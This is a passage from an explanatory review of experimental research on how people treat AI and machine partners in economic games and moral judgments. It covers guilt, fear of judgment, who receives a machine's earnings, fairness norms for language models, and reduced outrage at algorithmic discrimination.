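In the trust game, 44 percent of Japanese second players exploited the AI, compared with 66 percent of Americans. Only the players who exploited it gave these guilt ratings. If guilt holds people back, the ratings left out more of the guilt-prone people in Japan, because they had repaid the AI. The Japanese players who exploited it still felt guiltier than the Americans who did. This favors the guilt explanation, because the true difference in guilt between the countries may be larger than the ratings show.

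Other comparisons fit the theory less well. Japanese participants who exploited the AI reported more guilt than Americans who exploited a human (2.5 compared with 1.5), yet second players in Japan repaid the AI less often than Americans repaid a human (56 percent compared with 75 percent). If the ratings meant the same thing in both countries and guilt drove people's choices, we would expect the Japanese players to repay more often. The few Americans who exploited a human may have been unusually immune to guilt, which would explain their low ratings. But then we could learn little from those ratings about the people who repaid, and the theory has to explain their choices.

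The Japanese participants were also angrier and more disappointed after exploiting the AI. Guilt may have mattered less than general discomfort with the outcome or with having taken part in it.

Consumer researchers have addressed the problem of timing by asking about anticipatory guilt, the guilt people expect to feel if they do something wrong. In *AI increases unethical consumer behavior due to reduced anticipatory guilt*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2023) attribute worse behavior toward AI and robots to a drop in this feeling. Their studies included lottery, tutoring and clothing retail settings. In another set of studies, people were less willing to report an error to an AI checkout than to a human cashier, and they felt less guilty about it. The same happened with ordinary self-checkout machines, so a machine does not need to seem intelligent to have this effect.

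These studies measured guilt but did not change it, which leaves room for doubt about whether guilt affects what people do. Suppose a customer thinks that keeping extra change from a machine hurts nobody. That belief would make her more willing to keep the money and also reduce the guilt she expects to feel. Willingness to keep the money and low expected guilt would then be correlated even if guilt had no influence on the decision.

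Experimenters can get closer to the cause by changing what people believe about the machine. Lee, Lucas and Gratch had people play dictator, ultimatum and negotiation games with machines, and varied whether the machines seemed able to feel. In exploratory analyses, people related only to the machines they saw as having feelings. This fits the idea that guilt requires a victim who can suffer, but people may also sympathize with a machine that seems to have feelings, or simply like it more. The experiment therefore gives stronger support to the broader idea that perceived feelings matter than to the specific claim about guilt.

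### Shame and the fear of being judged

People can feel guilty even if nobody else will ever know what they did. Shame and the fear of losing face usually depend on a real or imagined audience that can think badly of them. People might feel less guilt toward a machine because it cannot be hurt, and less shame because it cannot disapprove.

The trust game does not separate guilt from shame. A human first player learns that the second player took everything. Even though she is anonymous, the second player may dislike what he thinks of her, whereas an AI presumably has no opinion of her. If the experimenters never told the human first player why he had earned nothing, the second player would have less reason to fear his opinion but just as much reason to feel guilty. With about 80 second players in each group, the experiment would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop in repayment half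 as large as the one Karpus and colleagues found when the first player was an AI instead of a human.

Some evidence from service settings supports the fear of judgment as an explanation. *No one is watching* (Espartel, Rohden and Araújo, 2026) reports a pilot study and three experiments in which people dealt with either a human employee or an AI agent, for example at an airline or a computer retailer. Those who dealt with the AI reported stronger intentions to behave unethically, and the researchers found that this was because they felt less judged. The researchers rejected anticipated guilt, a sense of entitlement and moral disengagement (persuading oneself that one's usual moral standards don't apply) as explanations.

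The effect was strongest when people did not regard being moral as central to who they are and the misconduct was also hard to detect. Prompting people to think about being evaluated did not make them feel judged by the AI. Evidently, they did not believe it could disapprove of them, rather than having just forgotten that someone might.

However, in developing their hypotheses, Espartel and colleagues argue that feeling less judged can reduce anticipated guilt. If so, guilt may be one of the steps between being judged and behaving honestly, and a finding that judgment matters more would not show that guilt is irrelevant. The experiments also measured what people said they would do, whereas participants in the trust game gave up real money, although only a small amount.

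Lies can help separate the two explanations. If people only feel less guilty about deceiving a machine, they should tell it more lies of every kind. In one set of experiments, customers were more likely to lie to an AI agent than to a person for material gain, but less likely to lie to it for social benefit. Reduced guilt alone cannot explain the second result. That result makes sense if people see little point in impressing a machine, which we would also expect if they do not care about its disapproval.

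Researchers have proposed many other causes. Espartel and colleagues list four earlier papers that propose anticipated guilt, while others propose social judgment, moral disengagement, perceived risk, empathy or the sense of being monitored. Questionnaires measuring these causes tend to overlap, so a team that measures only one or two may attribute the effects of the others to the cause it favors.

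In *Unethical Consumer Behavior Following Artificial Intelligence Agent Encounters* (2025), Lei and colleagues found in one field study and four scenario experiments that people behaved worse toward an AI presented as a servant than toward one presented as a partner. They attributed this to moral disengagement. The absence of a human cannot explain the difference, because both agents were machines.

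### Machines as outsiders

De Melo's other work treats the problem as one of group membership. In this view, people divide the world into "us" and "them", and by default they count humans as "us" and machines as "them".

The usual objection, which Karpus and colleagues raised in 2021, is that people expect less cooperation from outsiders but expect as much from an AI as from a human. The Japanese data mostly support this objection. But people can also favor their own group because they care more about its members, regardless of how much cooperation they expect. The dictator game isolates this motive, since the recipient makes no decision for the giver to predict.

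In *Social Categorization and Cooperation between Humans and Computers*, De Melo, Carnevale and Gratch (2014) gave 47 people 20 lottery tickets each to share with a recipient. They gave an average of 33 percent to a human and 15 percent to a computer agent. But participants knew that nobody would receive the prize if the agent won, so they had a good reason to keep the tickets even if they did not think of the agent as an outsider.

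In a second experiment, 184 students played the game with a human or an agent represented by a virtual face. They gave 23 percent to recipients whose face matched their own ethnicity and 13 percent to the others. They gave humans 21 percent and agents 15 percent. The two preferences appeared to be independent, so a matching face increased giving to agents about as much as it increased giving to humans.

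The third experiment is a harder test of the group account. In it, 116 students could keep their tickets, invest them in their own team of three, or invest them in a pool shared with a rival team of three. De Melo and colleagues measured favoritism by how much more students put into their own team than into the shared pool.

| Teammates | Rival team | Favoritism, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
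| Humans | Humans | 13 |
| Agents | Agents | 14 |
| Humans | Agents | 8 |
| Agents | Humans | 1 |

The last row fits the theory, because loyalty to the team and loyalty to humans conflict there. In the third row the two loyalties align, so favoritism should have been strongest, but it was weaker than when both teams were of the same kind. The differences among the first three rows may be due to chance, but either way they do not show that loyalty to humans adds to loyalty to a team.

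*Cooperation with autonomous machines through culture and emotion* (De Melo and Terada, 2019) tested the account in a Prisoner's Dilemma with 468 Americans and 477 Japanese. Participants played 20 rounds with a partner they believed was either human or a machine. Everyone actually played against the same script, which defected first and then copied the participant's previous move. The partner had a virtual face typical of either the United States or Japan.

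When the face was from the other country, participants cooperated in 41 percent of rounds with humans and 34 percent with machines (p = 0.042). When the face was from their own country, the difference between humans and machines was not significant. De Melo and Terada concluded that a simple cultural cue can make up for a machine being an outsider.

This conclusion is less certain than it sounds. The researchers analyzed the two kinds of face separately and found a barely significant gap with one and no gap with the other. They didn't show that the gap differed between the two, so it may not depend on the kind of face. They also note that, when partners showed no emotion, participants tended to cooperate more with foreign humans than with humans from their own country, perhaps to avoid seeming prejudiced. Part of the gap may therefore come from unusual generosity toward foreigners, in which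 case the familiar face closed the gap partly by removing that generosity.

Facial expressions had a clearer effect. Participants cooperated in about 45 percent of rounds when their partner looked happy after mutual cooperation and regretful after exploiting the participant, compared with 29 percent when the partner seemed to enjoy exploiting them. With the friendlier expressions, participants did not cooperate significantly less with foreign-looking machines than with foreign-looking humans. A machine that shows regret may seem capable of feeling, as in the experiment by Lee, Lucas and Gratch, but the expression also signals that the machine will cooperate in the next round.

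Evidence from a similar game is weaker still. In *People's Biased Decisions to Trust and Cooperate with Agents that Express Emotions*, De Melo, Carnevale and Gratch analyzed data from 84 participants and found no overall difference in cooperation with humans and agents (p = 0.44). They reported a bias anyway, because friendly expressions significantly increased cooperation with humans but not with agents. However, the direct test of whether the expressions worked better for humans was far from significant (p = 0.49).

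### What might differ between the countries

The 2019 experiment also found no significant difference between Americans and Japanese in how they treated machines, which seems to conflict with the trust game results. But the partner in the 2019 experiment retaliated, so even selfish players had reason to cooperate, and cooperation depended less on guilt. Within each half of the data, the experiment had only slightly more than a 50% chance of detecting a country difference as large as the 14 points in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma.

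If the difference in the trust game is real, its cause is unclear. People often point to Japan's tradition of animism and the Buddhist belief that objects can have souls. According to research that Karpus, Shirai and colleagues cite, Japanese people are more likely than Americans to believe that robots can feel emotions and more willing to judge them morally. But a general fondness for robots is an unlikely explanation, because a review of 50 studies found that people in Japan and Korea perceive robots less positively than people in several Western countries do, despite seeing more of them.

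Japanese participants may instead have worried more about their reputation, even when dealing with a machine, or been more likely to imagine a person who would benefit from the AI's earnings. Either could make people feel bad about exploiting an AI even if they don't believe it has feelings.

The evidence does not fit a broad contrast between East and West well either. In five experiments with 900 Chinese participants, customers behaved more unethically toward AI agents than toward human staff. Traffic research has also found that people in China consider it more acceptable to mistreat an automated vehicle than a human-driven one.

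Differences in procedure could also have contributed. The American sessions took place before the pandemic and the Japanese ones during it, although Americans still exploited the AI in the trust game in 2020. The descriptions of the AI also differed slightly. In English, the AI was "sensitive to outcomes" and aware of the "points" both players could earn. The Japanese wording was closer to "caring about outcomes" and mentioned bonuses instead of points. Japanese participants may therefore have had more reason to think that the AI wanted its share and would receive money. Changing the description in the United States in 2020 did not stop people from exploiting the AI, so this small difference could explain the result only if the wording affected people in Japan more.

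With only two countries, researchers cannot separate these influences, because every difference between Japan and the United States fits the result equally well. Comparing people within Japan would help more than adding a third country. If beliefs about robots' feelings are responsible, Japanese participants who think robots feel nothing should exploit the AI about as often as Americans do.

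## Who receives the machine's earnings

People in Japan may have repaid the AI more often than Americans did because they imagined someone collecting its earnings. If so, the two groups differed in what they assumed about the money, not in how they felt about machines. The same uncertainty affects most comparisons between human and machine partners, because replacing a person with a program changes who makes the decisions and usually also removes the person who would gain or lose from what the participant does.

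In the ultimatum game, rejecting a person's offer of $2 out of $10 costs that person $8, but rejecting the same offer from a computer punishes no one if nobody receives the computer's share. A responder may therefore find both offers equally unfair and still accept the computer's.

An experimenter can give the computer's share to a real person, who is usually not to blame for the offer. A responder who sees this person as the computer's owner may want to reject a low offer as punishment, while one who sees a bystander may accept it so that the person still gets the money. Adding a beneficiary can therefore raise or lower the rejection rate.

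### What participants learn about the money

*Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines* (von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis, 2023) examined the instructions from 160 experiments with machine players. In 132 of the experiments, the instructions did not mention what happened to the machine's money. The 2019 trust game in which Americans exploited the AI is one of these.

Experimenters who explain where the machine's earnings go sometimes say that nobody receives them. They did so in five of the 160 experiments, in one case by stating that "the robot player is computerized and receives no earnings". GPT-5.4's points likewise counted toward nobody's pay in one of the bargaining groups that Fu and colleagues ran.

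The money can also return to the laboratory. In an ultimatum game in *Social reward and nonsocial reward processing across the adult lifespan* (Smith, Sharp and colleagues, 2024), participants responded to offers of 5 to 50 percent of $16 or $32. The researchers told them that a computer partner's winnings would go back into the general pool of lab funds. This is financially the same as paying the winnings to no one, since the researchers keep the money either way, but it reminds participants that someone keeps it.

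A third possible recipient is an institution. In their 2020 replications, Karpus and colleagues told half the participants that the AI earned money for the institution it represented.

Finally, the money can go to a person. In seven of the 160 experiments, it went to a "token player", someone who took no part in the game but collected what the machine earned. In two others, it went to the programmer who wrote the algorithm.

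In another 14 experiments, researchers told participants that the machine itself earned the money. In one, they described the machine as "programmed to make as much money as possible for itself". In a survey of 299 people that von Schenk and colleagues cite, agreement that machines need or want money averaged 26 on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 83 for humans, but agreement that machines can behave as if they want money averaged 65. Telling participants that a machine earns the money may therefore make it seem to have a stake in the game, even though no person gains anything.

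### What people give to a machine

Von Schenk and colleagues then tested how much these descriptions matter. They paired each of 899 Americans with either a human or a machine, and described the machine's earnings in one of five ways. Some participants played a dictator game, choosing 30 times between two ways to split money with their partner. In each choice, one split paid the participant more. Other participants chose between the same splits after their partner had let them decide instead of taking a fixed outcome. Depending on the fixed outcome, this either helped or hurt the participant. One of the 30 rounds counted for real money.

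The next table shows how often participants shared, with both games combined, and how many of the 160 earlier experiments used each description.

| Partner and destination of the money | Earlier experiments | Shared |
|---|---|---|
| Human, who keeps it | n/a | 29.9% |
| Machine, an uninvolved participant receives it | 7 | 24.3% |
| Machine, its programmer receives it | 2 | 23.5% |
| Machine, no information | 132 | 14.5% |
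| Machine, which earns it | 14 | 13.4% |
| Machine, nobody receives it | 5 | 9.4% |

Sharing was 20.6 percentage points lower with a machine whose earnings went to nobody than with a human. When the earnings went to an uninvolved participant instead, the gap shrank by 15 points. Nearly three-quarters of the gap was therefore due to the missing recipient, and the rest to having a machine in between.

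When participants had no information about the machine's earnings, they shared with it about half as often as with a human. People in the 2019 trust game also lacked this information, and they repaid the AI a little less than half as often as they repaid a human. People may therefore seem willing to exploit machines partly because they doubt anyone would be hurt. This doubt may also partly explain the wider finding that people are much less generous toward artificial agents, since few experiments name a recipient for the agents' earnings.

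People's beliefs about who receives the money seem to matter more than where it actually goes. The programmer in this experiment was one of the researchers, who put the earnings back into the research budget. Money that "nobody" received stayed in that budget too. Participants still shared two and a half times as often when they believed a programmer would get the money.

Von Schenk and colleagues also estimated how much weight participants put on the other side's earnings. When a participant is ahead, this weight is beta in the Fehr-Schmidt formula. It averaged 0.35 toward a human, about 0.25 toward a machine with a human beneficiary, and roughly zero toward the other machines. A beta of 0.35 means that a person who is ahead would pay about 53 pence to give the partner £1. When the partner was a machine whose earnings went to a person, the amount was about 31 pence.

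Participants with a human partner put an additional weight of 0.13 on the partner's earnings after a favor. Participants with a machine partner also returned favors, but only when a person received the machine's earnings. This is somewhat odd, because that person, the token player, had done nothing to earn their gratitude. Participants may have treated the machine as acting for the token player, or they may have felt that they should return a favor and that only a person could receive something in return.

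The estimates are less informative about envy. Von Schenk and colleagues conclude that people dislike being behind whether their partner is a human or a machine. But the Fehr-Schmidt alpha, which measures this dislike, was only 0.07 toward humans and between −0.04 and 0.12 toward the machines. A responder with an alpha of 0.07 would accept any offer above about 6 percent of the sum. Participants showed so little envy toward anyone that the experiment could hardly have shown whether envy changes when someone receives the machine's earnings.

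The researchers also sorted participants into types, and the share classed as "spiteful" rose from 11 percent with a human partner to 55 percent when nobody received the machine's money. That label is probably too strong. The selfish split always paid the participant more, so someone who ignored the machine's points would make the same choices as someone who wanted it to have fewer.

A similar drop in generosity appears when people work for money. In *Rac(g)e Against the Machine?*, Corgnet, Hernán-González and Mateo found that people who worked with robots performed worse than those who worked with humans despite the same monetary incentives, especially under team pay. The researchers attribute this partly to a lack of altruism toward robots. They also found that a lack of envy toward robots mattered when people were paid for their own output, which does not fit well with the idea that people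 envy humans and machines equally.

### Convenient guesses

Participants who aren't told who receives the machine's earnings must guess, and some guesses make selfishness easier to justify. After the games, von Schenk and colleagues asked their no-information group what happened to the machine's earnings, and about 42 percent said nobody received them. The researchers then showed the same instructions to 150 people who did not play, and only 18 percent gave this answer. Von Schenk and colleagues concluded that the players' beliefs were self-serving.

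However, 21 percent of the people who did not play thought the experimenters kept the money, compared with 4 percent of the players. Adding the two answers together shows that 46 percent of players and 40 percent of non-players thought the money never left the laboratory, so the groups differed mostly in how they described the same outcome. Different research assistants sorted the two sets of answers and may have separated these categories differently.

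The difference may still be partly self-serving, since taking money from nobody feels more innocent than taking it from a researcher. The players gave their answers after choosing, so they could have thought of them later as excuses. Asking people before they play would help show whether the belief influences the choice.

### Offers and rejections when a person benefits

These results concern giving, and a beneficiary might affect bargaining differently. Ozkes, Hanaki and colleagues (2024), in *Ultimatum Bargaining*, studied offers and acceptances in an ultimatum game against humans and algorithms. They described one algorithm as imitating human behavior and another as maximizing its gains, and left a third unexplained. They also varied whether a person benefited from the algorithm's earnings.

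Participants generally treated humans and algorithms alike, and it generally made no difference what type of algorithm they faced, including whether it was trying to maximize its gains. But they were more willing to give up higher payoffs when a person received the algorithm's money.

Ozkes and colleagues' abstract does not separate proposers from responders, so this result could mean two different things. Proposers give up money by making larger offers, so they may have been kind to the person who received the algorithm's earnings. It is also possible that responders, who give up money by rejecting offers, were more willing to punish when a rejection would cost that person money.

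Fu and colleagues' experiment does separate the roles. The next table covers their three groups of 26 people. All offers are out of 100 points.

| | Human partner | GPT-5.4, nobody benefits | GPT-5.4, a person may benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average opening offer by participants | 41.7 | 38.2 | 38.3 |
| Equal splits among 130 opening offers | 27 | 9 | 11 |
| Participants' acceptance of opening offers below 50 | 85.3% | 86.0% | 97.6% |

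As proposers, participants offered the model about 3.5 points less than they offered a person, whether or not anyone benefited from the model's points. Proposers in the large ChatGPT project also offered less when the model decided for another participant, who received the money. Self-interest might explain part of this, because proposers who expect a model to accept lower offers can try to keep more for themselves. But GPT-5.4 accepted low offers about as often as people did, and participants had some chance to learn this over ten rounds.

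As responders, participants treated the model and a person almost the same when nobody benefited from the model's earnings, and they rejected 18 of the model's 129 low offers. When someone might benefit, they rejected only 3 of 126. The model's offers were nearly always 40 points in both groups, so the size of the offers cannot explain the drop.

Inequity aversion predicts the opposite. A responder who dislikes earning less than another person has more reason to refuse 40 points when a person receives the machine's 60. Participants seem to have been unwilling to take 60 points from someone who had done nothing wrong. The same concern need not raise offers, because proposers give up a point for each extra point they give the beneficiary.

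Fu and colleagues' statistical test overstates the strength of the evidence because it treats the decisions as independent. Each person responded to about five opening offers, so four people who refused every offer could have produced nearly all 18 rejections.

The researchers also did not tell participants outright that the model's points could go to someone else, only that their own pay might depend on an AI's earnings. Each participant had a 50 percent chance of receiving what the AI had earned in the same role against another participant. Someone who misunderstood this might have accepted low offers in the hope of receiving the model's 60 points herself. Everyone had passed a comprehension quiz, which makes the mistake less likely. The rule also halved the average cost of rejecting an offer, so on purely financial grounds we would expect more rejections in this group.

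### Paying to avoid an AI

*For What It's Worth* (Erlei, Das and colleagues, 2022) reports an ultimatum game with 480 participants in which responders chose whom to bargain with: a human proposer, a human with an AI decision aid, or an autonomous AI acting for a human who made no decisions. A person stood to receive the proposer's earnings in all three cases, so concern for the recipient cannot explain why people would avoid an AI that bargains for a person.

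Most responders chose a human over the autonomous AI, and they demanded more money to reach an agreement with the AI. Erlei and colleagues also paid participants for accurate predictions of how each kind of opponent would behave. Most of those who expected to earn more from a human chose the human, but even those who expected to earn more from the AI overwhelmingly avoided it.

This is good evidence that some people object to the AI itself as a bargaining partner, but it is less clear that their objection concerns fairness. They may want a human to take responsibility for the offer, or may find an AI unpleasant to deal with. Letting people choose a partner also drew their attention to the difference between humans and AI, much as mixing human and AI proposers in one session does.

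The higher demands seem to conflict with Fu and colleagues' finding that people became more accepting when the model's earnings could go to someone else. Participants may have seen the beneficiary differently in the two studies. Erlei and colleagues' AI replaced the proposer, so a responder could regard the person behind it as her opponent. In Fu and colleagues' game, the person who might lose was another participant with no connection to the offer.

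### When a beneficiary does not prevent exploitation

In two sets of experiments, people still exploited cooperative machines when the machines' earnings went to someone else. Karpus and colleagues found this with an AI that earned money for an institution, and Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues found it with an agent that played for a human. At first sight, both results contradict the idea that people exploit machines because doing so hurts nobody.

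These results conflict less with von Schenk and colleagues' findings than they seem to. Most of the lost sharing returned when a person received the machine's earnings, but participants still shared about a fifth less often than with a human partner. Second players in the ChatGPT project sent back about 8 percent less when the model had decided to trust them, even though another participant received the money. We would therefore expect a modest amount of exploitation when a machine plays for a person. The Spanish team also found no difference in cooperation in one-shot games, which both von Schenk and colleagues and the ChatGPT project used.

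Participants' continued exploitation of the institutional AI is harder to explain. In the 2019 trust game, a second player repays if she puts a weight of more than 0.3 on her partner's earnings. Von Schenk and colleagues estimate a weight of about 0.25 for a machine with a human beneficiary, and a favor adds perhaps 0.13, for a total of 0.38, so the average participant should repay. With no beneficiary, the total is close to zero and she should take everything. The exploitation therefore suggests that participants gave an institution much less weight than a person, although estimates from one game may not carry over to another.

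That would be understandable, because repaying the AI would have earned the institution only $1.40, too little to make a noticeable difference to it, and participants did not know who, if anyone, would benefit. Karpus and colleagues accept that earning money for an institution differs from benefiting a particular person. Their result shows that naming a recipient is not enough to stop exploitation, but people might be less selfish if a specific person stood to lose.

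### Separating the machine from the person behind it

Giving the machine's money to an uninvolved participant makes the comparison with a human partner fairer, but a human partner both makes the offer and receives the money, while the uninvolved participant only receives it. Participants may treat the two recipients differently for that reason.

A better design would pay the human decision-maker a flat fee, so that neither the human nor the machine has a stake in the outcome. It would then need four groups.

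| Who decides | An uninvolved participant receives the money | Nobody receives the money |
|---|---|---|
| A person on a flat fee | Group 1 | Group 2 |
| A machine | Group 3 | Group 4 |

Comparing groups 1 and 3 would show how much people care whether a human or a machine decides when the same kind of person stands to lose. Comparing groups 3 and 4 would show how much they care about the person behind the machine. Group 2, which none of these experiments includes, would show whether people also stop caring about fairness toward a human when nobody receives the money. If they do, leniency toward a computer when nobody receives the money is weak evidence about how people treat computers in particular. A fifth group could play the ordinary game with a human who keeps the money, to connect the results to earlier work.

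The instructions would have to state who receives the money, and participants would have to show they understood this before playing. Each group should include some people who respond to low offers and others who play a dictator game, because having a beneficiary may make people accept more low offers without making them give more. Detecting a difference in rejections half as large as the one in *Money talks* would again take about 230 responders in each group.

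## The fairness standards people apply to machines

People's behavior in a game doesn't always show what they think is fair. For example, a responder may accept a computer's low offer even though she considers it unfair. Researchers have therefore also asked people how a machine should behave, which responses to it are acceptable, and how much blame it deserves.

### How experimenters measure a norm

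If an experimenter asks people whether an offer is fair, they can give whatever answer makes them look good. Norm elicitation gives them a financial reason to answer carefully. Participants rate how socially appropriate an action is, such as keeping £8 out of £10, and earn a bonus if their rating matches the most common one in their group. Someone who sees nothing wrong with keeping £8 still does best by reporting what she thinks most others will say, so the ratings measure shared expectations more than private opinions.

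Economists expect these ratings to predict behavior because breaking a norm has a psychological cost. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, describe this cost with a formula from earlier research. For a person who divides £10 in a dictator game and gives away g, where g is less than 5, it becomes

U = (10 − g) − gamma × (5 − g)²

The first part is the money she keeps. The second is the penalty for falling short of the norm, which here is an equal split. Gamma is how much she cares about that norm. She does best by giving 5 − 1 / (2 × gamma). With a gamma of 0.25, she gives £3. If she cares half as much, she gives only £1, although she still believes an equal split is right.

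People could be less generous toward a machine because they think they owe it less, or because they care less about giving it what they owe. Norm elicitation can detect only a change in what people think they owe.

### When a language model divides the money

Niszczota and Antoniou ran two experiments with samples chosen to represent the British and American populations. In September 2025, 1,153 people in the United Kingdom rated every way of dividing £10 in whole pounds in a dictator game. About half read that a person would choose the split, and the rest read that a person had delegated the choice to a language model.

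The researchers predicted that the most appropriate split would be more generous for the model than for a person. They also expected lower ratings for the model overall, especially when the dictator kept more than half.

Ratings ran from −1 (very inappropriate) to 1 (very appropriate), and neighboring answers were two-thirds of a point apart. The next table gives approximate averages, calculated from the researchers' regression estimates.

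| Amount given away | A person decides | A language model decides |
|---|---|---|
| £0 | −0.75 | −0.85 |
| £2 | −0.42 | −0.59 |
| £4 | 0.18 | −0.03 |
| £5 | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| £8 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| £10 | 0.13 | 0.20 |

An equal split had the highest rating in both groups, so people did not expect the model to give more than half. The other predictions held. Ratings were significantly lower for the model at every split from £0 to £7, and they dropped more for stingy splits than for generous ones.

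The differences were small. The largest, for gifts of £4, was equivalent to about three in ten people moving one answer down the scale. If we draw straight lines between the average ratings, a person's gift becomes more appropriate than inappropriate at about £3.45 and a model's at about £4.05, so the model had to give roughly 60 pence more to be acceptable.

People's rating of an equal split fell by almost as much as their rating of a £4 gift when a model made the decision. If they had only wanted more generosity from the model, they should have been as happy as before with an equal split. They seem to have disliked a model making the decision at all, and that dislike probably lowered their ratings of small gifts too, so those lower ratings may not reflect only a stricter standard of fairness.

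The instructions may also have confused people about who would receive the money. Participants were told that the model had taken over the task from a person, but also that the model received the £10 and kept whatever it did not give away. Someone who took this literally might object to a small gift because a program has no use for the rest. When the model decided, nearly twice as many people considered giving away the whole £10 the most appropriate choice, which makes sense if they thought nobody would miss the money.

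### When someone rejects an offer

In October 2025, 1,505 Americans rated how appropriate it would be to reject each possible offer in a $10 ultimatum game. In one group, both players were people. In the others, a language model acted for a person, making the offer or responding to it. This time, the instructions stated clearly that the money would go to the people.

Niszczota and Antoniou expected participants to think it more appropriate to reject a model's offer than a person's. They also expected participants to think it less appropriate for a model to reject an offer than for a person to do so, since people tend to see machines as tools that shouldn't punish anyone. They expected both differences to be largest for low offers.

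The next table again gives approximate average ratings. A positive number means that people considered a rejection appropriate.

| Offer | Person offers, person rejects | Model offers, person rejects | Person offers, model rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| $2 | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| $5 | −0.36 | −0.30 | −0.31 |
| $8 | −0.56 | −0.41 | −0.54 |
| $10 | −0.58 | −0.41 | −0.59 |

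Overall, participants considered it more appropriate to reject a model's offers than a person's (p < 0.001). The abstract reports this result but omits that the difference was significant only for offers of $6 or more. It was not significant for low offers, which are the ones people actually reject.

The Americans surveyed in 2025 did not think responders should be more lenient toward a model. This seems to conflict with the early experiments, in which people rejected fewer of a computer's low offers. But the model in the survey was acting for a person, while the early computers mostly acted for nobody, so we can't tell from the survey whether people would have seen a reason for leniency in those games.

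Participants also had no clear objection to a model rejecting offers on someone's behalf (p = 0.17). They rated a model's rejections slightly lower when the offer was $3 or less, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

Niszczota and Antoniou suggest an explanation for the odd result for generous offers: people don't want a model to be too generous with the money of the person it works for. If the model offers $8, that person keeps only $2. But rejecting the offer takes away the $2 as well, so it doesn't protect that person's money.

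Confusion is another possible explanation. If a quarter of the participants in this group had answered at random, the average rating would have moved from −0.58 to about −0.43 for a $10 offer, and from 0.48 to 0.36 for an offer of nothing. Both are close to the ratings in the table. The researchers found the same pattern after excluding people who gave the same answer to every question, but this would not exclude people who answered at random. Random answers pull the average toward the middle of the scale, so they cannot explain the dictator game result, where ratings of the smallest gifts moved away from the middle.

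### Judging by intentions or by outcomes

*How Humans Judge Machines* (Hidalgo, Orghian and colleagues, 2021) compared people's judgments of humans and machines across a much wider range of behavior than economic games cover. The researchers presented dozens of scenarios to 5,904 people in the United States, including biased hiring, surveillance, self-driving cars and the misuse of a national flag. Each participant read either that a person had acted or that a machine had done the same thing.

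Hidalgo and colleagues concluded that people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes. In their statistical models, the same harm counted more against a person who seemed to have intended it, while judgments of a machine depended mainly on the harm.

People can be stricter with machines than with humans when harm is accidental and more lenient when it looks deliberate. A driver who injures a pedestrian by accident can say he did not mean to, and participants forgave human drivers more readily than self-driving cars. When harm looks deliberate, people also blame a person for his intentions, which they do not do with a machine.

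Participants generally judged machines more harshly than humans in scenarios about physical harm, and less harshly in scenarios about unfairness. Differences in perceived intention explained most of the result for unfairness but not the one for physical harm, so people must have had some other reason for being harder on machines that injure someone.

People saw machines as having some intentions. They tended to think that a human had either fully meant an action or hardly meant it, while their ratings of a machine's intentions clustered in a narrower range. This fits the earlier finding that people see a robot as having moderate agency.

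An unfair offer in the ultimatum game usually looks deliberate. If people judge humans by intentions and machines by outcomes, they should blame a human proposer both for the unequal split and for choosing it, but blame a machine mostly for the split. They would then reject more offers from humans but still reject some from a computer, as in *Money talks*. They would also care less whether a program chose its offer or drew it at random.

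However, Hidalgo and colleagues' participants only read about events, and their answers didn't cost anyone money. They also took part when few people had talked to a language model, and someone who has heard a machine explain its reasons may attribute more intention to it.

Single scenarios can be misleading too. Earlier researchers found that people blamed a human for diverting a runaway trolley to kill one person instead of four, but blamed a robot for not diverting it. When Hidalgo and colleagues asked 200 people the same questions, the difference was slight and not statistically significant.

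### When an algorithm discriminates

Discrimination is a useful test because the act is clearly unfair and the motive matters a great deal. In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, Bigman, Wilson and colleagues (2022) told participants about a technology company that hired almost no women because its first round of screening systematically gave them lower ratings. Some read that a human resources specialist had done the screening, and others that a self-learning algorithm had.

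Among 770 participants, outrage averaged 73 out of 100 when a person had discriminated and 61 when an algorithm had. Participants also saw the algorithm as less prejudiced than the person, which statistically accounted for the whole difference in outrage. The researchers had first tested 240 people and found no significant difference (p = 0.098), then registered a plan to enlarge the sample.

They found the same pattern in five more studies of discrimination by race, age and gender. The differences ranged from 0.26 to 0.80 standard deviations. The smallest came from the largest study, which sampled 1,503 people chosen to resemble the British population, so the true difference may be closer to a quarter of a standard deviation than to half.

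People were still angry at the algorithm, and most agreed that it had discriminated. In another study, people were more outraged when the programmers were men from a company known for sexist practices. People also gave companies less credit for reducing gender inequality when an algorithm had done it. Similarly, Hidalgo and colleagues' participants gave machines less credit than humans for correcting a bias. Machines may receive both less blame and less praise because they lack motives.

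Xu, Yu and Peng (2022), in *Algorithmic Discrimination Elicits Less Desire for Moral Punishment than Human Discrimination*, measured the desire to punish instead of anger. In six experiments in China, each with around 200 participants, people rated from 1 to 7 how much they wanted to punish a person or an algorithm that had discriminated. Ratings were lower for the algorithm in all six, although the difference in the first was not statistically significant (p = 0.073).

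Xu and colleagues argue that people want to punish algorithms less because they think algorithms lack free will, meaning the ability to have acted differently. They measured this belief in two of the experiments. In two others, they tried to change it, which is a better test of their explanation.

Participants first read an article claiming that science had shown either that free will exists or that it does not. Those told that it exists wanted to punish a human who discriminated more than an algorithm that did (5.0 compared with 4.1). Those told that it does not exist wanted to punish the human less (about 4.2), roughly as much as the algorithm.

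When the researchers then said that the algorithm had free will and could have chosen differently, the desire to punish it rose from 3.9 to 4.6, compared with 5.0 for a person. In a later experiment, giving the algorithm a human name and letting it introduce itself in the first person raised the rating from 4.4 to 5.0, compared with 5.5 for a person.

These experiments show that what people believe about an agent affects how much they want to punish it, but free will may be only part of the reason. The algorithm with free will was also described as making its decisions entirely by itself, which gave participants less reason to blame the company. In another experiment, beliefs about free will explained only about a third of the difference between the human and the algorithm.

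In most of the scenarios, a manager was using the algorithm to hire people, so participants could also have blamed the manager. The researchers asked only about punishing the algorithm, and a participant who wanted to punish the manager had no way to say so. Hidalgo and colleagues found that when an organization hands work to AI, people assign more of the responsibility to those higher up.

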